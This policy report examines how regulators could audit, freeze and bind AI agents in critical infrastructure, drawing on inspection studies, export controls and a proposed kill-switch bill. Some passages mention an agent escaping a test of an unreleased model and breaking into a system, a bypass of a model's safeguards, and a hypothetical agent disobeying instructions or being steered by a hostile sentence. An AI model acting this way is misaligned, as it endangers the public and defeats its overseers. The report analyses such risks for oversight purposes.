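Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later study that used a true lottery. Between 2001 and 2010, 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces entered OSHA's lottery for inspections. Those selected had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and adjusting for that gives a 4% reduction per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

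Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported a larger effect from the same programme: 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference is probably that the 4% figure does not account for inspectors' visits to about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over.

An inspection probably prevents between 4% and 9% of serious injuries at the workplace for several years. The effect is modest but cheap to achieve. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each injury avoided. This excludes what employers spent on repairs.

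### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

California's inspectors work for the state, but in many other audits, the company chooses and pays the private firm that audits it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed a false report could lose certification, and the regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity. But people in the business said a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300, when a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been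 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to operate under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer controlled the fee. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more than the least accurate ones.

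Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

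Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The incentives therefore explain the change better than differences in auditors' honesty do. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

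The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which may be due to chance. The average effect also depends a good deal on a few extreme readings, since capping the highest 1% cuts it roughly in half.

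The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most because an honest audit was a serious threat only to owners whose plants were far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

### When the operator chooses the auditor

A water utility that hires its own auditor for its alarm agent has the same power over that auditor as the Gujarat factories had over theirs. Suppose one firm offers to send forbidden commands to a copy of the control system, and another offers to read the access policy for a third of the price. If the regulator accepts both reports, the utility will probably choose the second firm. The first must then test less or lose the business, so the quality of audits can fall even without bribery.

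North American power companies cannot choose their auditors because they are audited by a regional body, which is funded by charges spread across electricity users. Contractors in the Defense Department's certification scheme, by contrast, choose and pay their assessors.

A regulator could adapt the Gujarat rules to agents by assigning each operator an auditor from an approved list, paying the auditor from a fund that all operators contribute to, and having a second team repeat one audit in five. An auditor who invented 15 reports in a year would then have less than a 4% chance of having none of them rechecked. The second team would need to test the same version of the model, because a vendor's update between the two visits could make a careful auditor look dishonest.

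Adopting only the cheapest part of this package would be risky. Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together and could not isolate each one's effect, although auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They reasoned that higher fees without rechecks would achieve little, since an auditor could keep the money without changing anything. Assigning a new auditor every year has a drawback where the auditor must first learn a complicated system, as in a control room, and they suggest longer assignments for such cases.

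### What water inspectors found

The 2018 federal law on water security mostly requires documents. Larger water systems must write a risk assessment and an emergency plan. According to EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (May 2024), over 70% of the systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were violating these basic requirements. Some had left out whole sections of their assessments or plans.

Inspectors also found faults that the documents would not have shown. Some utilities had kept default passwords or used a single login for all staff, and some had left former employees with access.

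The 70% figure can't be used to estimate how many American water systems are insecure, because the EPA did not explain in the alert how it chose the systems, and inspectors who go where they expect trouble will find more of it. A section missing from one utility's paperwork may also matter less than a default password at a utility whose paperwork is complete. In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, about 9%. The two figures are compatible, because a scan from the internet cannot detect a shared login or an unfinished plan.

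### The EPA's withdrawn memorandum

The EPA had earlier tried to reach far more utilities through sanitary surveys, the inspections of public water systems that states already conducted about every three years. In a memorandum of March 3, 2023, the agency told states that existing regulations required these surveys to also cover the cybersecurity of operational technology.

Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court in April, arguing that it was a new rule that the EPA had issued without the required public notice, as JD Supra reported. Water associations, including the American Water Works Association, also sued, according to WaterWorld's *EPA withdraws cybersecurity survey requirement for water systems* (2023). The court suspended the memorandum on July 12, and the agency withdrew it on October 11. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March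 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) encouraged states to carry out the reviews voluntarily.

The associations had also told the EPA that the surveys would be ineffective and a burden on utilities and states, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). Their concern about effectiveness was reasonable, because the people who carry out sanitary surveys mainly know wells, tanks and treatment, and many would have struggled to judge a control network. But most American water systems are too small to fall under the federal law on risk assessments, so without the surveys they may have no routine cybersecurity inspection at all.

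A regulator that interprets an old inspection rule to cover AI agents could face the same challenge. FERC has a stronger legal basis for examining AI tools in its audits, because the grid standards already require companies to control access to the systems those tools can reach. Where no such requirement exists, a formal rule or a new law would take longer to make but would be harder to overturn.

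### Chemical plants since inspections ended

The American chemical industry shows how stopping inspections affects what a regulator knows. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites, about 3,200 of them by 2023, to meet 18 security standards, including ones for fences, staff vetting and cybersecurity. Each site wrote its own security plan. CISA's inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

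Inspectors were carrying out about 160 inspections of chemical sites a month, and more than a third found security gaps, according to Murray (2023) in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) gives examples, including intrusion alarms that nobody monitored and missing background checks. Inspectors had the gaps added to the sites' security plans for repair, so writing a plan had evidently not been enough to reveal them.

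The programme's authority expired on July 28, 2023, after a bill to extend it for two years passed the House 409 to 1 but stalled in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul, who would not agree to a deal before the deadline, said the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) cites a GAO review that partly supports the second complaint. The review found some duplicate requirements in six of eight other federal programmes, but also gaps between them.

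Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Mark Green, who chaired the House committee responsible, had asked GAO to study the possible effects of ending the programme, and said he guessed the lapse would reveal them.

Three years after the lapse, its effect on security is still largely unknown. GAO reported that CISA had not assessed it as of June 2026. CISA can no longer require sites to report their chemicals or admit inspectors, and it has stored the old inspection records so poorly that GAO judged them too unreliable to use. Sites can now stop monitoring alarms or patrolling fences unless another rule requires them to, and the number that have done so is unknown.

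Murray estimated in November 2023 that hundreds of gaps had gone unidentified in four months. At the same rate, the total would exceed 2,000 by December 2026. This projection assumes that inspectors would have kept finding gaps at the old rate, and it does not show whether the sites have become less secure.

The evidence is better for one measure that has ended, which was checking people against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme had checked about 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the list. Companies cannot do this check themselves, and the companies and associations that GAO interviewed said losing it was their biggest security challenge. GAO spoke to only six companies, so their views may not be typical.

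CISA offered voluntary site visits in place of inspections. The number of its staff working directly on chemical security then fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency stopped most of the visits. A voluntary service needs staff as much as a compulsory one does, and an agency short of money may find the voluntary one easier to cut.

Paul's prediction came partly true because the inspections had been producing the information people needed in order to notice. A law that creates audits of AI agents could guard against this by requiring the regulator to keep its findings in a usable form and publish totals every year.

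### Do audits produce security or paperwork?

Critics of compliance regimes say that operators learn to satisfy the auditor without improving their security much. Gujarat's old audit system is strong evidence for this. It had certified auditors, regular visits and standard reports, yet at least half of its particle readings at the plants the researchers checked were false passes. The American water law could have a milder version of this problem, because a utility cited by the EPA for a missing section could write it without changing any passwords.

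The chemical programme's measure of success had a similar weakness. HSToday reported CISA's claim that the programme had improved security at facilities by nearly 60% on average. But GAO had found in 2018 that the government's method for measuring performance relied on approved security plans and did not count what inspectors later verified, so a site could get credit for a fence it had not yet built. If the 60% figure rests on the same method, it shows only that plans improved.

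However, the California firms had fewer compensation claims after inspections, and the Gujarat plants under the new rules released less pollution. A company cannot easily produce either result by writing a better policy. In both cases, independent inspectors examined the workplace or the chimney, and a regulator could punish any violations they found. The paperwork objection is therefore convincing against audits of documents alone, but much less so against audits that include equipment tests.

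### Which results apply to AI agents

The finding about who pays the auditor should apply to AI agents with little change. An auditor who needs the client's business next year is under the same pressure whether auditing emissions or software. That pressure may do more harm with agents, because few regulators could tell a careful test from a superficial one by reading the report.

The effect of California's inspections on workplace injuries is a poor guide to how much inspections would improve the security of AI agents. Workplace injuries are common enough for managers to see whether a repair has worked. An alarm agent may run for ten years without an incident whether it has an engineer's login or a properly restricted one, so managers may not be able to tell whether restricting the login helped.

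This also makes it harder to decide where to send auditors. OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its sites better. They found that it could have prevented nearly as many by going where it expected the most injuries. Regulators have no comparable history for agents and would have to rely on inventories like New York's.

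Of the things an auditor can check about an agent, its permissions are the most like a pollution reading, because two competent auditors who export the same account's permissions on the same day should get the same list. Rechecks of permissions would therefore work much as they did in Gujarat's pollution audits. Tests of behaviour are less repeatable. If an agent gives in to 2% of attacks, an honest auditor who tries 50 will see no failures about 36% of the time, while a second auditor may see two or three. Paying auditors according to how well their results match would then reward luck. It would be fairer to check recordings of the first auditor's tests to confirm that the tests took place and every failure was counted.

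The five years of benefit in California may not carry over to AI agents either. A machine guard tends to stay in place, but an agent's permissions and model can change soon after the auditor leaves.

A regulator could measure how audits affect agents by choosing the first utilities to audit at random. A year later, it could try the same forbidden commands at audited and unaudited utilities and compare the results.

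## Deployment freezes: powers, costs and evasion

A deployment freeze stops an AI agent until its operator has fixed a fault. For example, an auditor may find that a water utility's alarm agent is using an engineer's account. The repair could take weeks, and without a freeze the agent could still change chemical dosing during that time. A regulator can also order a freeze before any audit, when it suspects a problem but doesn't know how many operators have it.

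### Four kinds of freeze

| Kind | Usual trigger | Scope | Duration | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on new installations | Doubts about a class of agents, often before any harm | Agents not yet running | Months, while the regulator develops a test | Each new agent passes the test |
| Disconnection order | A known flaw or intrusion in running systems | Every installed copy of the affected product | Days or weeks | The operator has repaired the product and changed its credentials |
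| Vendor ban | Distrust of the supplier | All of the vendor's products, and sometimes products built on them | Usually indefinite | Often none |
| Operator's own pause | An incident, a failed test or an unexplained change in behaviour | Anything from one permission to every agent | Hours to months | Set by the operator, if at all |

A halt on new installations disrupts operators least, because they don't have to shut down any working systems. It would not stop an agent that already sorts a utility's alarms. A disconnection order would, but the utility would then need people to sort the alarms that same night.

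In 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to stop buying them (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). The department cited the risk that data could reach the Chinese government. The vendor ban also covers other firms' tools built on DeepSeek's models, so an agency has to find out which model each of its tools uses. The order is dated July 24, but the department did not post a public notice until October 19.

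Several large American banks have imposed limits of their own. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and Bank of America is restricting them until it has settled who is liable for payments that an AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). These limits apply to customers' agents, not the banks' own. The banks also have a commercial motive, since lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. AI developers sometimes pause their own work, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but that doesn't stop an agent already running at a utility.

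### Whether any government has frozen operators' agents

No public record up to early December 2026 shows a government ordering infrastructure operators in general to stop running AI agents.

China has come closest to a deployment freeze. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install the agent software OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal. Certain employees were not allowed to install it even on personal phones that used the company's network.

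*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) notes that the report relied on unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. If the report is accurate, China halted new installations of OpenClaw on office devices at state bodies. The report does not show whether the notices covered control rooms or other AI agents, or what would end the restriction. China's industry ministry also published security guidelines for OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, so officials probably expected people elsewhere to keep using it.

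In June 2026, a US government order to an AI developer cut operators off from two models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American operators.

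Some operators regained access before the public did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The models had been on the market for only three days when the order came, so few operators can have depended on them. The same order against a model that had run hospital or utility agents for a year would have been much more disruptive.

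Bank regulators have so far asked questions rather than frozen deployments. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that American regulators want to know whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, and that European supervisors are pressing banks for better recovery plans.

### Why a freeze needs a release condition

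The Commerce Department never published what Anthropic had to do to get the June order lifted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the department to state the threat and the steps that would remove it. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic maintained that many weaker models could find the same flaws, though it had an interest in saying so. Without published conditions, outsiders couldn't judge whether the government had removed a danger or just settled a dispute.

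A freeze with no release condition tends either to lapse or to become a ban. It burdens operators every week, while nobody can see the incidents it prevents. An official who lifts it may be blamed for the next incident and will get little credit if nothing happens. If the affected companies are influential, they can press the government until it ends the freeze with the fault still unfixed. If they can easily buy another product, nobody has much reason to push for the freeze to end, so it becomes a ban.

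The first outcome occurred on the American power grid. In May 2020 President Trump signed an order against installing grid equipment from foreign adversaries where it posed an undue risk, and in December the Energy Department barred certain utilities from installing some Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended Trump's order in January 2021, and the department revoked its own in April. Both decisions resulted from the change of president rather than from any test of the equipment.

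Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is an example of the second outcome. A 2017 Homeland Security directive told federal agencies to stop using its products. That directive led to a 2018 law on excluding risky suppliers (Mayer Brown, 2025), and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky software to anyone in the United States. The DeepSeek order relies on the same law. The first order published under that law, against the software company Acronis, has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). An open-ended order may be reasonable when the concern is a vendor's ownership or home country, which the vendor can't fix with a patch.

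Italy handled its 2023 block on ChatGPT better. About two weeks after the block, Italy's data-protection authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, including a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on April 28, four weeks after withdrawing it.

A regulator could require three things before the alarm agent restarts: the agent has its own account, an attempt to change chlorine dosing with that account fails, and the vendor states which model is running. The order should also name who checks these conditions, and expire on a set date unless the regulator explains in writing why it must continue.

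### Who can order a freeze

CISA has the fastest power, but only over federal civilian agencies. Its emergency directives can make an agency disconnect a product within hours. In October 2026, CISA gave agencies until October 29 to deal with flaws that attackers were exploiting in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A water utility with the same flaws had no duty to act. Agencies don't always comply with binding requirements. Government auditors found that agencies had not taken mandated steps to secure operational technology (Starks, 2026, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*).

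For private operators in the United States, the power depends on the sector:

- In transport, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue security directives to pipelines, railways and airlines without the usual public consultation. A directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it. TSA first used this power for pipeline cybersecurity in 2021, after a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, and has kept renewing those requirements.
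- In electricity, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures for 15 days at a time once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. The emergency has to involve an attack or a geomagnetic storm, so an agent that tripped breakers by mistake probably wouldn't qualify. NERC's regional bodies can order a company to correct a breach of the grid standards immediately if it poses an imminent threat.
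- In water, the EPA can issue emergency orders when contamination or a potential attack presents an imminent and substantial danger to health and local authorities have not acted. An agent that was already lowering chlorine doses might meet that test. An agent that merely had permission to do so might not.

None of these laws mentions AI agents, and an operator could challenge an order that applied them too broadly. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer sued over the June order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

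European authorities have broader powers. Under NIS2, a national authority can order an essential operator to stop conduct that breaches the directive. If the operator misses a deadline to fix the breach, the authority can suspend its authorisation for some or all of its services until it complies, or ask a court or licensing body to do so. The release condition is clear, but a regulator is very unlikely to suspend a city's water supplier over one agent. The EU's AI Act is better suited because it lets national authorities require a company to correct or withdraw an AI system that presents a risk, and restrict the system if the company refuses. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require developers of general-purpose models to restrict or recall them.

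### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 to create a shutdown power aimed at AI firms. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system or cut off particular users. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order it to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48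 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the department did not respond for five days. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The water utility would not be a covered company, but its vendor's model might be covered. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for instance by disobeying instructions in a critical infrastructure setting. The bill sets no minimum damage for this second kind of incident. If the alarm agent raised its own thresholds against instructions, the department could arguably act against the underlying model, which would affect every customer using it. The proportionality requirement should rule out a full shutdown over one utility's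 alarms.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident and Lieu's office presents it as a response. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

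The bill sets no end date or release condition for a shutdown order, which is a more serious omission for operators. When the department writes its rules on shutdown capability, it would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty and only requires the AI company to notify affected operators as far as practicable.

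Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

### When a freeze repays its cost

Suppose a large utility's agent saves $50,000 a week in labour but adds $80,000 a week in expected losses, including losses to the public. Running it does $30,000 more harm than good each week. Stopping it and later restarting it costs $300,000 for temporary staff, testing and retraining. The net benefit of a freeze lasting T weeks is therefore

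$30,000 × T − $300,000

The freeze breaks even after ten weeks, and a twelve-week freeze gains $60,000. A four-week freeze loses $180,000, even though the agent was doing more harm than good.

Suppose half the use continues in secret, perhaps because night staff paste alarms into an AI tool on their own phones. The freeze then avoids only $15,000 of net harm a week, or $180,000 over 12 weeks. It loses $120,000 overall and would need 20 weeks to break even. The result could be worse, because the utility can't log or restrict a tool it doesn't know about.

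These sums can change greatly when the danger is acute. If attackers started using a known flaw and raised the expected loss to $400,000 a week, a freeze would recover its fixed cost in six days. If the utility then repaired the flaw and restricted the agent's account, cutting the added loss to $20,000 a week, the agent would be worth running, and each further week of the freeze would waste $30,000. This is another reason to tie the end of a freeze to a repair instead of leaving it open-ended.

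All of this assumes that people can still do the agent's job. After two years with the agent, the engineers who knew which alarms mattered may have retired, and their replacements may never have worked a night without it. If manual sorting now adds $40,000 a week in expected losses from missed alarms, the original freeze avoids $80,000 of losses a week but costs $90,000 a week in lost savings and missed alarms. It loses $10,000 a week on top of the fixed cost, so a twelve-week freeze loses $420,000 and no length of freeze breaks even. An operator can guard against this by having staff work without the agent one night a month, and a regulator should check whether it does before ordering a disconnection.

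A narrower freeze often works better. Suppose ranking alarms provides $35,000 of the agent's weekly savings and adds only $10,000 in expected losses, while clearing alarms and restarting pumps provides the other $15,000 in savings and adds $70,000 in expected losses. Removing only the agent's power to act would then yield a net gain of $55,000 a week, compared with $30,000 from stopping the agent altogether, and would probably cost much less to arrange.

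### Evidence from past freezes

The best-known disconnection order followed the discovery that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring tool. On December 13, 2020, CISA told federal civilian agencies to immediately disconnect or power down machines running affected versions and to report by noon the next day. Agencies could not reconnect the machines until CISA gave instructions for rebuilding them. Within weeks, CISA issued conditions for using the product again, but it didn't formally close the directive until January 2026.

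The order probably prevented further intrusions through Orion, but it came about nine months after the first customers had downloaded the malicious update. By then the hackers had broken into at least nine federal agencies and stolen credentials that worked without Orion, so disconnecting it could not remove the hackers. Agencies also lost a tool they used to monitor their networks when they badly needed one.

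In January 2024, CISA told agencies to apply temporary protections to remote-access products made by Ivanti. When attackers found ways around those protections, CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect the products. An agency could reconnect a product after resetting it to factory settings, installing a fixed version and replacing its passwords and keys. These requirements are a good model for the conditions for lifting a freeze on an AI agent. The disconnection order was issued on January 31, too late to prevent a breach at CISA itself, where intruders had used an Ivanti product to enter the agency's chemical-security system between January 23 and 26.

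Both orders show that a government can disconnect software quickly when it has authority over the users and can name the affected product. The number of attacks they prevented is unknown, because no comparable group of agencies kept the products running. A similar order covering AI agents would be harder to carry out. An agency could search its network for Orion, but a utility may not know which of its tools contain an agent or which model that agent uses.

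Removing a vendor from infrastructure takes much longer, as the bans on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei show. In 2020 the US Congress told smaller telecom companies to replace equipment from Huawei and its rival ZTE, and later provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. Approved claims came to about $4.98 billion. Congress didn't provide the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, and many companies had put off the work because they lacked money. Britain gave its phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, more than seven years after the decision. Ministers estimated their restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

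An operator can switch off an agent far faster than it can replace a radio mast, but replacing the agent is still difficult. A utility that has connected its maintenance schedule, staff rota and alarms to one vendor's agent must rebuild those connections before another product can do the work. Small operators will struggle most, and a ban without funding may leave the old product running for years.

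Italy's ChatGPT block provides the best evidence on evasion. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of over 8,000 professional users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools that bypass internet blocks also rose significantly, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, an anonymity network.

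The recovery is consistent with developers bypassing the block, but the researchers didn't observe individual developers doing so. Some may have switched to other AI tools or gone back to working without one. The large fall in output is also less certain than it looks. In a 2024 follow-up covering more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same researchers found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

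Evasion would probably be less common in a control room than among Italian programmers, because a utility can block outside connections and an employee can't restart a pump from a chatbot on a phone. But the employee can still ask the chatbot for advice, such as which alarm to ignore. China's reported limits on personal phones suggest that officials there expected this kind of evasion. Managers could also evade a freeze by renaming the agent "workflow automation". An order that prohibits any AI-driven software from sending commands to equipment would be harder to evade than one that prohibits "agents".

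### The case for and against

The best argument for a freeze is that many operators can share the same flaw. If 300 utilities run alarm agents on one model and an attacker finds a sentence that makes it close chlorine alarms, all 300 could fail on the same night. Each utility may be right that its own risk is small, but none of them considers the chance that neighbouring suppliers will fail at the same time. Audits are too slow to prevent this, and regulators impose fines only after the harm has occurred.

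A freeze also gives the vendor a reason to produce evidence, because it can't sell the agent without it. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) similarly argues that authorities should be able to require advanced AI developers to accept a temporary suspension until independently reviewed evidence supports going ahead, and that uncertainty shouldn't automatically count as permission.

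Opponents can reply that a freeze on a whole class of agents stops the well-secured ones along with the rest, which removes an operator's reward for securing its agent. A freeze may also weaken defenders, since a utility that uses an agent to sort intrusion alerts would respond more slowly while criminals went on using theirs. The American government seems to have recognised this in June, when it restored Mythos 5 to organisations that defend infrastructure before lifting the other controls. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a further concern for businesses about the Lieu–Moran bill, that a shutdown ordered because of one customer's incident could interrupt work at many others.

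These objections are strong against freezing agents as a class, especially while regulators lack inventories showing who runs them and whether staff could take over. They are much weaker against a short order that stops one product from controlling equipment while its vendor repairs a known flaw. The utility could keep using the agent to rank alarms, and its engineers would restart the pumps themselves.

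## How binding rules reach AI agents

Unlike a temporary freeze, a binding rule applies for as long as an agent runs, and an operator that breaks it can face a penalty before anything goes wrong. The water utility's alarm agent can fall under general security duties because it logs in to a system that the law already protects, and under AI-specific rules because it is an AI system doing a certain kind of work.

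General duties already exist, so FERC's auditors could examine AI tools in 2026 without a new standard. But the wording of these duties often assumes that only people log in. NERC's glossary has long defined "interactive remote access" as access that a person initiates, and excluded communication between systems. An engineer who connects to a major substation from home falls under this definition and must use multifactor authentication. A company could argue that the requirement doesn't apply to an agent connecting from its vendor's cloud, because the agent is not a person.

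Rules written for AI can deal with problems that are not in older laws, such as text that misleads a model. But these rules must define the systems they cover, and a vendor can often avoid the rules by describing its product differently.

### Naming a control or naming a result

A prescriptive rule specifies the control an operator must use. For example, when staff log in with only a password, the grid standard CIP-007 requires it to have at least eight characters if the equipment allows. The operator must also have these passwords changed at least every 15 months where feasible, and an auditor can check compliance in minutes.

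A performance rule requires a result and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. For an agent, the rule might be that a stolen credential must stop working within ten minutes, or that no automated account can change chemical dosing.

A prescriptive rule might require a new password for the alarm agent every 90 days. A thief who steals the password at a random moment could then use it for another 45 days on average. Under a performance rule that makes credentials useless after ten minutes, the average would be five minutes. Neither rule would stop the utility from letting its agent use an engineer's account that can open every valve, so a regulator would need to add the limit on dosing.

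Performance rules work badly when nobody can measure the result. In the earlier example, 5% of utilities without the controls have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of utilities with them. If a rule only prohibited serious incidents, 95% of the utilities without the controls would therefore comply in any given year. A better rule would set a requirement that an auditor can test during a visit, such as a limit on what the agent's account can change.

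Some operators would still rather have a list of controls. A town water utility with one IT employee may find it easier to buy a gateway the rule specifies than to prove that its own design works.

Old equipment complicates either approach. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised grid standards that excuse companies from some requirements "per system capability", that is, when their equipment cannot meet them. Companies could apply this exception themselves (Federal Register, 2026). FERC told NERC to write criteria for overseeing its use and for protecting the equipment in other ways. A rule on agents would need similar criteria, because many pump controllers cannot tell one user from another.

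### The law in December 2026

| Law | Status | Whom it binds | How it covers an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | In force | Companies on the North American bulk grid | Through the systems the agent can access |
| CIP-003-11, for low-impact grid systems | Approved; compliance comes later | The same companies | Through remote logins and network traffic |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Mostly medium and large operators in the EU | Through general security duties |
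| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Enacted; duties start December 2, 2027 | Vendors and operators | As a high-risk AI system |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | In force | Operators of essential services | Through general security duties |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Pending | Those operators and some of their suppliers | Through general security duties |
| UK amendments on AI incidents | Proposed | Not yet settled | Through reporting and review of AI incidents |
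| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | Organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure | Through a required risk policy |

#### The grid standards

The CIP standards are the most detailed of these rules, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Most control systems on the grid are classified as low impact, so fewer requirements apply to them. However, an attacker who took over many of these systems at once could do as much damage as one who took over a large plant.

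To address that danger, CIP-003-11 requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect those users' login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or between low-impact sites that outside networks can reach. FERC describes the standard as "objective-based", which puts it closer to a performance rule. Each company chooses its own method and keeps records for auditors.

An agent that runs 40 small wind farms from a vendor's cloud has the kind of shared access that worries FERC. If the agent counts as a remote user, the company will have to authenticate it. But authentication only establishes who is logging in, so an agent with a valid login and too much authority could still shut down all 40 farms.

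Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that detecting an attack achieves little without a duty to respond. Ravnitzky wanted mandatory response times, but FERC declined because, according to the Federal Register, companies must already have incident response plans and NERC intended to develop further guidance. Haddad and Ravnitzky's argument is stronger for AI agents, since an agent under an attacker's control could send commands to every site before an engineer had read the alert.

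#### NIS2

NIS2 covers much more, including energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Member states had until October 17, 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so a small town's water company may fall outside it.

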